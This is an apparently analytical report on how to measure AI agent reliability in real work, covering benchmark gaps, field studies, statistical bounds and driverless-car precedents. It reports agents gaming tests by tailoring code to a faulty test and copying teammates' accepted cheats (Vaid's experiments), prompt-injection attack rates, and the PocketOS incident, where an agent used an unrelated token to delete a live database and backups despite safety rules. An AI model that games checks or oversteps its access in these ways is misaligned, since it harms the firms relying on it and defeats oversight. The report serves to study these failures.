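The results consistently show that agents do worse on ordinary work than on tests. People disagree about how this gap will change. If progress on hard-to-check work follows progress on test tasks with a fixed delay, a firm can expect results similar to today's test results in its own work a year or two later. If progress on hard-to-check work is inherently slower, the gap will keep growing, and test results will become a worse guide to ordinary work every year.

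The main reason to expect slower progress on work that is hard to check is the way models are trained. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. This works best when a program can check each attempt immediately. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was right.

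Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is already growing. Naam compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

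Naam puts the benchmark-based horizon at the frontier for September 1 at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. If success fell with task length as steeply as it does in METR's usual curves, an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would succeed on only about 28% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own. If the 12-minute horizon and the 46% success rate describe similar work, success at OpenAI falls unusually slowly with task length, and many of the failures on short tasks have little to do with length.

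Some of those tasks may be impossible, an objection that Naam also discusses. An employee might ask for a result that the data can't support, or forget to give the agent access to a file. METR tries to remove such faults from its tests. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's average curve, that would make its 80% horizon about a fifth as long, and a 33-fold gap would shrink to about 7-fold.

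The widening gap is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test trend itself has sped up. With a fixed delay,

gap = 2^(delay / doubling time)

An 18-month delay produces about a sixfold gap if test horizons double every seven months, and a 32-fold gap if they double every 3.6 months. The gap can therefore grow fivefold while the delay stays the same. Meanwhile, ordinary work would still be improving at the older, slower rate.

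Four months of OpenAI data can't settle the matter either. Over that time, a horizon grows 2.2-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months, and 1.5-fold if it doubles every seven. A difference of that size could arise because researchers gave their agents harder work over the summer, and OpenAI reported in September that agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks.

The idea of a fixed delay has some direct support. METR rated the tasks in its original 2025 paper for messiness, based on features such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the tidier ones. However, even the messiest tasks were fairly tidy by workplace standards. METR's more recent ratings for evaluation design also show clear progress within a year.

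Epoch's two rounds support both sides. If the tasks and grading were comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in about a month, which is not slow progress, while OpenAI's best model did not improve. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so in this case models with similar benchmark scores had very different results on work tasks.

Difficulty of checking may be the wrong way to predict which jobs agents do well. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Inference code is easier to test automatically than most office work, since a program can compare its output and measure its speed. A firm that judged jobs only by how easy they are to check would have expected the agents to do better on the inference tasks.

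On balance, the evidence doesn't yet justify forecasting that the gap will keep widening. There is even less support for a precise estimate of the delay, because no one has tracked the same set of hard-to-check tasks for long enough.

### Measurements that could settle it

The most useful comparison would record when agents reach each of several levels in tests and when they reach the same levels in ordinary work. In the invented example below, the horizon in tests doubles every 3.6 months, and agents reach a one-hour horizon in ordinary work 18 months after they reach it in tests. After that, the horizon in ordinary work doubles either at the same rate as in tests or half as fast.

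| Horizon | Tests reach it | Work reaches it, fixed delay | Work reaches it, slower progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Month 0 | Month 18 | Month 18 |
| 4 hours | Month 7 | Month 25 | Month 32 |
| 16 hours | Month 14 | Month 32 | Month 47 |

The first row doesn't help tell the two explanations apart. In the second, the delay is still 18 months under one explanation and has grown to 25 under the other, so a clear answer could take a year or more of regular measurement.

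The tasks would have to stay the same throughout, including those agents have already solved. They should come from several kinds of work, and experts should first confirm that each one is possible with the information provided. Graders shouldn't know whether a person or an agent did the work. Recording the rubric score as well as whether an employer would accept the result would show progress on tasks agents haven't yet completed.

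Graders' standards can also rise as they get used to better work. To detect this, evaluators could mix some of the first year's work, from both people and agents, into each later round. If the same report scored 80% in 2026 and 70% in 2027, the graders would have become stricter, and evaluators could correct for it before measuring how much the agents had improved.

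## Whether better models or better operation makes agents reliable

After finding the refund defect, the billing firm could switch to a better model, or keep its model and change how it operates the agent, for example by comparing customers' balances every night. Two kinds of comparison could show which helps more. One changes only the model, keeping the people, tasks, tools and safeguards the same, and the other changes only how the agent is operated.

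### Why most field data mix the two

Interventions per session fell at Anthropic, but the model, the staff's experience and perhaps their work changed over the same months, and any of these could have caused the fall. Most firms' records have the same problem.

Researchers who try to hold these things constant also have problems. In August 2025, METR began a trial to measure how much AI speeds up developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust its results. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost the people who gain most from AI. Working times were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. Some developers also told METR that they took on different types of tasks once they had agents.

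The project an agent works on matters as well. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests take to be resolved lies between projects, even after accounting for the agent and the change itself. Resolution time doesn't measure correctness, and acceptance has a similar weakness. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that a project's acceptance of an agent's attempts to speed up its code was associated with the agent's track record there, but not with the tests or measurements supplied. The study reran 30 accepted changes, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

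Pooling data across developers and projects can make a comparison of models misleading. Over seven days in July and August 2026, the merge rate in public projects was 2.6 percentage points higher for pull requests naming Anthropic's Opus 4.8 than for those naming its stronger model, Fable 5. When *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

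### The same developers without their best model

Hua also studied a case where the model changed while the people and projects stayed the same. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, a US export control directive cut off all access to it until July 1. Most of its users went back to Opus 4.8, which had scored 69% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding agents, compared with 80% for Fable 5. Hua followed 297 of these developers and compared them with 8,908 others who had never named Fable 5 in a pull request, to adjust for changes that affected everyone.

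| Outcome | Change with access to Fable 5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within 7 days | +1.4 points | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Reverted within 30 days of merging | 0.0 points | −0.4 to +0.4 |

Five ordinary model upgrades in 2026 gave a similar result. In the week after switching, developers' merge rate fell by 0.9 percentage points and the share of pull requests that failed an automated check rose by 0.3 percentage points. Neither change was statistically significant.

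This is the best available evidence on changing the model in real work, but we can learn little about reliability from it. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged their own requests 95% of the time, usually with no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows that the developer thought the work was finished, as the billing developer did. Developers were already merging more than 90% of their pull requests, which left little room for improvement. After access returned, only 27% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5, which would dilute any effect.

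Hua suspects that developers mostly delegate work that the older model can already do. If so, a better model would make little difference to those jobs, but it might help with harder ones.

### A randomised comparison of two models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant the same task, which removes differences between jobs. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active human time to speed up a script that fine-tunes (adapts) an existing AI model. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

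The pilot measured speed, not reliability. But the same design could show whether a better model needs fewer corrections, if METR counted them for the same amount of progress rather than per hour. If both groups made two corrections an hour, each would make 16 in eight hours, and the models would look equally reliable. But the Fable 5 group would have needed only about nine corrections to get as far as the other group did with 16.

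The finished scripts would also need an independent test, since a script can run faster because the agent has broken part of the training. The test could compare the models that the old and new scripts produce. If participants said before the test whether they trusted their script, the results would show how many silent failures each group had accepted.

Rabanser and colleagues also kept the operation fixed and found only small reliability gains, but their agents worked alone, so the result can't show how a better model would change the work of a person and an agent together.

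### Sessions with and without an automated check

In the most direct field comparison of two ways of operating agents, Anthropic compared Claude Code users who approved actions manually with users who let auto mode's automated check decide. It used only sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The model also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm that scored 7 or more and that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

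These rates are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose 63 of 10,000 manual sessions and 63 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions contained serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flagged all of them. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions overall but 2,625 auto-mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though harm was equally common. That might happen if blocked commands, which do no damage, often triggered a flag. Differences in flagging could also hide part of any real benefit of auto mode.

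Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Someone working on a live database may have kept manual approval because mistakes there do serious damage, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. The comparison doesn't match sessions by task, user or model, so it only roughly holds the model fixed.

The grading adds another uncertainty. A user who clicks "approve" on a deletion has agreed to it but may never have asked for it. The manual figure could change considerably depending on whether the grader counts that click as a request. This ambiguity rarely arises in auto mode.

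The automated check also did better in Anthropic's planted-command experiment, and self-selection can't explain that result. So an automated check probably prevents more harm than habitual clicking. But the flagged sessions don't show that it prevents 62% of the harm, as a simple comparison of the two rates would suggest.

### Which failures a safeguard could have reached

Checking commands is only one way to improve an operation. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and judge which safeguards could have caught the error. Errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, or about 60 of the 95 runs, no agent acted on it.

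An independent checker that read this evidence might have prevented many of them. Restoring the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs, because the fault often lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. But nobody applied these safeguards, and a checker can see the evidence and still overlook it. The finding also supports the case for better models, since a better agent might have used the evidence itself.

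Some failures had little to do with the agents' abilities. In 26 of the 58 runs from one part of the collection, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

### The same model alone and in a team

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the clearest experimental evidence that operation matters. It reports 17 experiments on when coding agents cheat. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Vaid told the agents not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete.

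When agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put the same model into teams that shared a record of each member's code, marked "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Previously accepted code could have the same influence in a firm where several agents work on the same code.

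Part of the effect came from the word "accepted". In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, the record still showed other agents code that passed the test, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated.

Other changes in operation worked better. When the record contained a cheat that nobody had marked as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to two. But when the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated.

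Starting with a fresh agent also helped. When agents continued in the same conversation, those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record.

The effect of the record depended on the model.

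| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | Cheated with one in view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The Opus 5.5 figures come from a separate experiment, in which the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Luna's 44% is well above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because the record's instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another of Vaid's experiments, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat.

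These experiments show that testing an agent alone can miss behaviour that appears as soon as it reads other agents' accepted work. The rates don't predict how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every problem made honest success impossible and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The ranking of models may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

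### When human guidance becomes part of the model

Vaid's experiments varied what agents saw, not how much people helped them. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction As Intelligence Part2*, varied human help on AI research tasks where a person could follow a run for more than 30 hours. People stepped in when the agent drifted off course, pointing out mistakes or giving strategic advice. But the researchers used these runs to train a model, which then worked without help.

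The model, GLM-4.5, scored 11.9 on a set of 20 research tasks before training, 12.7 after training on runs without human guidance, and 21.9 after training on guided runs. If all the tasks counted equally, about a quarter of the 10-point gain after training on guided runs came from a single task, whose score rose from 22.9 to 75.7. Because the study tests the effect of guidance in the training data, it doesn't show how much supervision helps an agent in use. But it suggests that corrections people make today can improve a later model, in which case the operation that produced the training data deserves some of the credit for the better model.

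### How a better model changes what safeguards achieve

How much a safeguard helps can vary greatly between models. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test agents against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent. The evaluator ran 72 attacks ten times each. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Agent | Without an automated check | With an automated check |
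|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |

Adding the check stopped about 70% of the attacks that had worked against GPT-5.6 Sol. Switching to a Claude agent without a check would have stopped more than 99% of them, leaving almost none for a check to stop. These figures reflect differences between Codex and Claude Code, including their checks, as well as differences between the models. They also cover only one danger, hidden instructions. A firm that dropped the check because its model resists hidden instructions would lose protection against the model's own destructive commands.

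A better model can also lead people to take bigger risks. Suppose an agent ruins 2% of a firm's jobs and each ruined job costs $1,000, an average loss of $20 per job. A better model ruins only 1%, but the firm trusts it with jobs where failure costs $5,000, so the average loss rises to $50. Hua saw no sign of this in the week after an upgrade, when developers' pull requests were about as long and complex as before, but a week is probably too short for people to change what they are willing to delegate.

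Reviewers may also become complacent as failures get rarer, so a firm could get less benefit from an upgrade than tests of the model alone would suggest.

### A two-by-two experiment

To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign each job to an older or newer model, and to one of two ways of operating it. In the simplest version, the agent either works alone or has a person review its plan and result. Experts would then inspect all the accepted work for serious errors, without knowing which group it came from. The table shows four possible outcomes, as serious errors per 1,000 jobs. (All the figures are invented.)

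| Possible outcome | Older model, alone | Newer model, alone | Older model, reviewed | Newer model, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the model | 200 | 50 | 180 | 45 |
| Mostly the review | 200 | 180 | 50 | 45 |
| Both help equally | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Review stops helping | 200 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The first two rows end with the same 45 errors, so a firm that changed the model and the operation together couldn't tell which change had helped. In the third row, review catches half the errors with either model, but that means it prevents 50 errors per 1,000 jobs with the newer model, compared with 100 with the older one, so a firm might reasonably spend less on review after upgrading.

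In the last row, reviewers correct only ten of the newer model's errors, compared with 50 in the third row and 100 for the older model. A firm that judged the agent by its correction rate would therefore prefer the last row to the third, even though the last row leaves almost twice as many errors in the accepted work.

Review could stop helping because people pay less attention, or because the newer model's remaining errors are harder to see. Planting the same errors in both models' work would help distinguish these explanations. If reviewers caught fewer of them in the newer model's work, that would point to less attention. Reviewers would first need to handle many jobs from one model, because they can't become complacent about an agent that is new to them.

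The experiment would also need two stages to find out whether people give better models riskier work. In the first, everyone would do the same jobs, as in METR's pilot. In the second, participants would choose what to delegate, and the researchers would record how often failures happened and how much harm a failure would do.

Running this experiment on long jobs would be expensive. It would need about 430 jobs in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 100 errors per 1,000 jobs to 50. If each job would take a skilled person three days, as the billing job would, even checking the results could take years of expert time. A first experiment would probably have to use jobs that take a few hours, so it wouldn't show whether review works as well on longer ones.

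## How much evidence high-stakes delegation would need

An experiment with 430 jobs in each group could show that a safeguard halves an agent's serious errors, from 100 per 1,000 jobs to 50. That result might satisfy a firm that wants help with internal scripts, but no firm would accept that error rate for payroll. Showing that an agent does much better takes far more evidence, and the amount needed depends on how much harm a failure would do.

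### The same failure rate with different losses

The expected loss is the average loss per job:

expected loss = p × (1 − d) × L

Here p is the chance that the agent gets a job wrong, d is the share of failures that someone catches before they do harm, and L is the cost of an uncaught failure after the firm has undone whatever it can.

Suppose an agent gets 1% of jobs wrong and a reviewer catches 40% of the failures. In one kind of job, the agent tidies up a customer database. Rebuilding a ruined database would cost $10,000, but the firm keeps daily copies and can restore one for $200. In the other kind, the agent pays a $10,000 invoice, and a wrong payment goes to a stranger who keeps the money. (The figures are invented.)

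| Per 1,000 jobs | Database | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 10 |
| Uncaught failures | 6 | 6 |
| Loss from each uncaught failure | $200 | $10,000 |
| Total loss | $1,200 | $60,000 |
| **Expected loss per job** | **$1.20** | **$60** |

The formula also gives the highest failure rate a firm can accept. If the firm can afford to lose an average of $5 per job, the agent may get up to 4.2% of the database jobs wrong, but only 0.083% of the payments. Being able to undo the damage reduces the average loss here as much as making the agent 50 times more reliable would.

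Damage can usually be undone only for a limited time, though. If the firm deletes its copies after 30 days but takes six weeks to notice a fault, as it did with the refund defect, the failure costs $10,000 instead of $200.

Expected loss is a poor guide when one failure could ruin the firm. A certain loss of $100 and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million have the same expected value, but a small firm might not survive losing the million. It makes sense to limit the worst case before trying to reduce the average loss.

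### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent completes n independent jobs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that gives a clean record only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

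p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an agent completes n jobs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 such jobs, the bound is 1%. An agent that does 20 jobs a day for 90 days without a failure has completed 1,800, which puts the bound at about 0.17%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean jobs needed | Time at 20 jobs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 30 | 1.5 days |
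| Above 1% | 300 | 15 days |
| Above 0.1% | 3,000 | 5 months |
| Above 0.01% | 30,000 | 4 years |
| Above 1 in a million | 3 million | 411 years |

For the two jobs above, the firm would need 72 clean database jobs but 3,600 clean payments.

The failure rate could be well below the bound, or even zero, so the bound isn't an estimate of it. But a clean record doesn't show that the rate is much lower than the bound. An agent that fails on average once in 200 jobs still has a 22% chance of completing 300 in a row.

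The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two. One failure in 300 jobs raises the bound from 1% to 1.6%, and the firm needs about 474 jobs in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%. The firm can't restart the count after a failure, because an agent that fails 1% of the time will almost certainly have at least one streak of 300 successes in 10,000 jobs.

The rule is most useful for short, frequent jobs. A firm that delegates one week-long job every week would need almost six years to collect 300 results. The shortage of long tasks is also one reason nobody has measured a 99% time horizon.

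### What weakens the bound

The rule of three assumes independent jobs that resemble the agent's future work. If a firm runs 30 tasks ten times each, its 300 results may count as far fewer independent ones, because repeated runs of the same task usually end the same way, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. If they always did, the 300 results would count as only 30, and the bound would be 10%. A record collected between February and November also can't show how the agent handles the year-end accounts.

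The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If people or tests detect only a share d of failures, a clean record limits the detected failures to 3/n, and the bound on all failures becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

With a detection rate of 40%, roughly what reviewers achieved in the planted-error studies, 300 apparently clean jobs rule out only failure rates above 2.5%. The firm would need 750 apparently clean jobs to rule out rates above 1%. The correction works only if every kind of failure has some chance of being detected. The billing job's tests had no chance of detecting the refund defect, so no number of passes would have ruled it out.

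Mislabelled results can also make an agent look worse, as when a faulty test marks correct work as wrong. The firm can investigate and remove these false failures, but people who get used to dismissing failures may also dismiss a real one.

A new model version weakens the record further. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that any software update to a self-driving car, or any change in its surroundings, could invalidate the experience collected before it. Agents have the same problem. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a firm that ran 20 jobs a day and upgraded immediately would have had to restart its record after about 1,500 jobs.

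The old version's record is still some evidence about the new one, since the firm's instructions, tools and checks may be unchanged, but there is no formula for how much weight to give it. A firm can stay on the old version for longer and miss the improvements. It can also save its past jobs and run the new version on copies of them, which might take days instead of months. That would reveal many of the new version's failures on familiar work, but not how it handles work the firm hasn't seen.

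### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Engineers in some industries aim for failure rates far below anything in the table. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) cites a requirement that some equipment in civil aircraft fail less than once in a billion hours. The reactor shutdown system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail at most once in every 10 million times it was needed. For a newer British reactor design, the limit was one in a billion.

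By the rule of three, demonstrating the aircraft target would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. For an agent with 1,800 one-hour runs and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 600 hours. Most office work doesn't need the reliability of a flight control system, but these industries are examples of what happens when the required failure rate is too low to confirm by testing.

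NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the classic argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

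Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after programmers removed one fault to less than 0.1% after they removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft target. But the last faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the projected time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

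Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a month and testers can try each input in a tenth of a second, they could reach the target in about 16 days. An agent that does one delicate job a month also works infrequently, but each test run might take hours, and someone then has to check the result.

Using several systems that check each other doesn't avoid the difficulty either. If two checkers each miss one dangerous error in 1,000, and they miss errors independently, both will miss only one in a million. But showing that they are that independent takes about as much testing as directly showing a failure rate of one in a million. Butler and Finelli thought it unjustified to assume independence without such evidence. The same objection applies to a firm that multiplies the error rates of two AI reviewers.

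Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that even tests combined with other evidence, such as the system's structure and the quality of the engineering, often fell short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude.

In 2011 they still held this view, but objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can do. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more tests, so the main doubt was now whether the test software recognised wrong answers, rather than whether there were enough tests. For agents on long tasks, that doubt is already serious after a few hundred runs.

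Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that the reliability of critical software can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though this is impractical in many others. Where measurement is possible, a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk. This is compatible with the 1993 argument, which rules out testing only for reliability targets that would take an infeasible amount of testing to verify.

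### What can supplement tests

Even a job that happens only once can provide plenty of evidence if its output has many parts. The billing migration affects thousands of customers. If the firm picks 300 of them at random, calculates their balances independently and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all balances are wrong. If 5% of customers had received refunds, the chance that a random sample of 300 would include none of them is about one in five million. The sample would almost certainly have exposed the refund defect, provided that whoever calculated the balances remembered to count refunds.

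Another approach is to put a simple barrier around the agent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a nuclear protection system can in principle consist of a few lines of code, while air traffic control depends on huge interacting systems. Engineers can inspect a few lines completely, and perhaps prove mathematically that they meet their specification. Nobody can do this for a language model, but a firm could do it for a small program that blocks every payment above $500. The agent might still make mistakes, but no single payment could exceed $500.

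Evidence about such a barrier concerns the chance that it contains any fault at all, which Littlewood and Strigini distinguish from the chance that a system fails on a given occasion. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden payment in one job out of 1,000, and engineers think there is a 1% chance that the barrier has a fault. If these two risks are unrelated, the chance of a forbidden payment getting through on any one job is at most about one in 100,000. The agent's rate of attempts can come from tests, but the 1% is a judgement, and the result is only as good as that judgement. Showing a risk this low by testing the agent alone would take years.

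Following good engineering practice is also evidence of reliability, but it is weaker. Littlewood and Strigini note that people who use IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, can't agree on how much reliability they can claim from following its recommended practices. They also complain that nobody collects data on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

When the evidence still falls short, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options: not using the system, using it with limited confidence in its safety, or openly accepting a less demanding target. Accepting more risk is a social and political decision, and they object to presenting it as a technical finding.

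### Judging driverless cars by human takeovers

Driverless cars provide a precedent for judging autonomy by how rarely people step in. California required companies testing them to report each year how far the cars had driven and how often someone had switched off the automation. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles published reports in February 2026 that covered more than 9 million test miles (California DMV, 2026).

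According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, a disengagement occurred when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. The second condition depended on the driver's judgement, so the count could change with the driver's nerves or attention even if the car stayed the same. A count of human corrections to an agent's work can vary in the same way.

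The rate also depended on where a company tested. If the same car needed one takeover every 20,000 miles in a quiet suburb and one every 2,000 miles downtown, the company could improve its figure tenfold by moving its tests from downtown to the suburb. A company could also have lowered the count by telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would have made testing more dangerous. The requirement applied only to cars with a testing permit, so the reports left out cars in commercial service, which mattered most to the public.

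Takeovers can still be useful if someone investigates them. Developers can reconstruct whether the car would have crashed if the driver hadn't stepped in. A firm could do something similar with agents by saving a copy of the work at each interruption and letting the agent continue from it in a sandbox. If the billing developer had done this after interrupting the agent's work on the invoice templates, the firm would have learned whether the interruption prevented any damage.

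California dropped the disengagement reports in April 2026. Companies must now report total miles, system failures, cars that get stuck in traffic and need a person to move them, and, during testing, hard braking. The state had previously learned about stuck cars only from social media and the news. The braking rule covers roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles per hour and applies when a car slows sharply for at least half a second and its speed drops by at least 3 metres per second. Sensors can measure this without relying on a driver's judgment.

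The new rules also require staged testing. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its cars for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver, and then at least 50,000 without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Even 50,000 miles without a crash could rule out only rates above one crash per 17,000 miles, about 30 times the rate at which Americans report crashes. The mileage requirement is better for catching obvious problems than for proving safety. Companies must therefore also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and its operation are safe.

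### From takeovers to crashes per mile

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The US traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three again, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

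That is the best case. If the cars were as deadly as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock pointed out that safer cars are harder to assess because there are fewer failures to count. They concluded that test-driving alone couldn't provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

Ten years later, Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, reports that its commercial fleet has driven nearly that far, with 271.3 million miles covered without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The fleet drove most of those miles while carrying paying passengers or travelling to and from them, so much of the evidence came from deployment rather than from tests beforehand.

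| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The rates imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With three events, the 95% upper bound is about 0.03 per million miles, still only a seventh of the human rate. So the company can show an advantage in serious crashes before it has enough miles to compare deaths alone. A firm could also learn sooner by studying an agent's moderate failures than by waiting for a disaster, although an agent that makes fewer small mistakes won't necessarily make fewer large ones.

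These are the company's own figures, and the comparison required many choices. Waymo adjusted the human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive and left out motorways. It also assumed that people fail to report 32% of crashes with any injury. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to pick a favourable benchmark. The miles were also driven with many versions of the software, so not all of them reflect the performance of the cars now on the road.

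The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, also found fewer crashes in an independent study with less data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than people over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for the cars and 4.06 for people. The cars crashed 35% less often than people in San Francisco but 4% more often in Austin, where the sample was small.

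The researchers had to filter the crash data heavily before they could compare the rates. They judged that a person would probably have reported to the police only 22% of the 736 crashes, across all companies, that happened on public roads with the automation switched on. Counting the rest would have made the cars look far more dangerous than human drivers, who rarely report minor crashes.

AI agents still have no standard measure of work like the mile in driving, and no record of failures like the police crash report. Firms don't agree on what counts as one job, and nobody has to report a failed one. Most firms also don't know how often their own staff make serious mistakes on the same work, so they can't tell whether an agent would do worse. A firm could start by checking a random sample of its staff's past work for the errors it worries an agent would make.

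### What incidents show about severity

A single incident can show how much damage a failure does and which safeguards were missing, but not how often agents fail. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent using Cursor and Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental firms. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes the incident based on the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane.

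The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing changes, when its login details didn't work. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a password-like token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. The token gave full access to the account at Railway, the company's cloud provider, and the volume had the same name in the staging and live systems. Railway's system did not require confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds, and PocketOS's customers lost their reservation records.

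A narrower token, different names, a confirmation step or a backup stored elsewhere might each have prevented or limited the loss. Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, but these were instructions that the model was able to break. Nine seconds is too short for a person watching the screen to step in.

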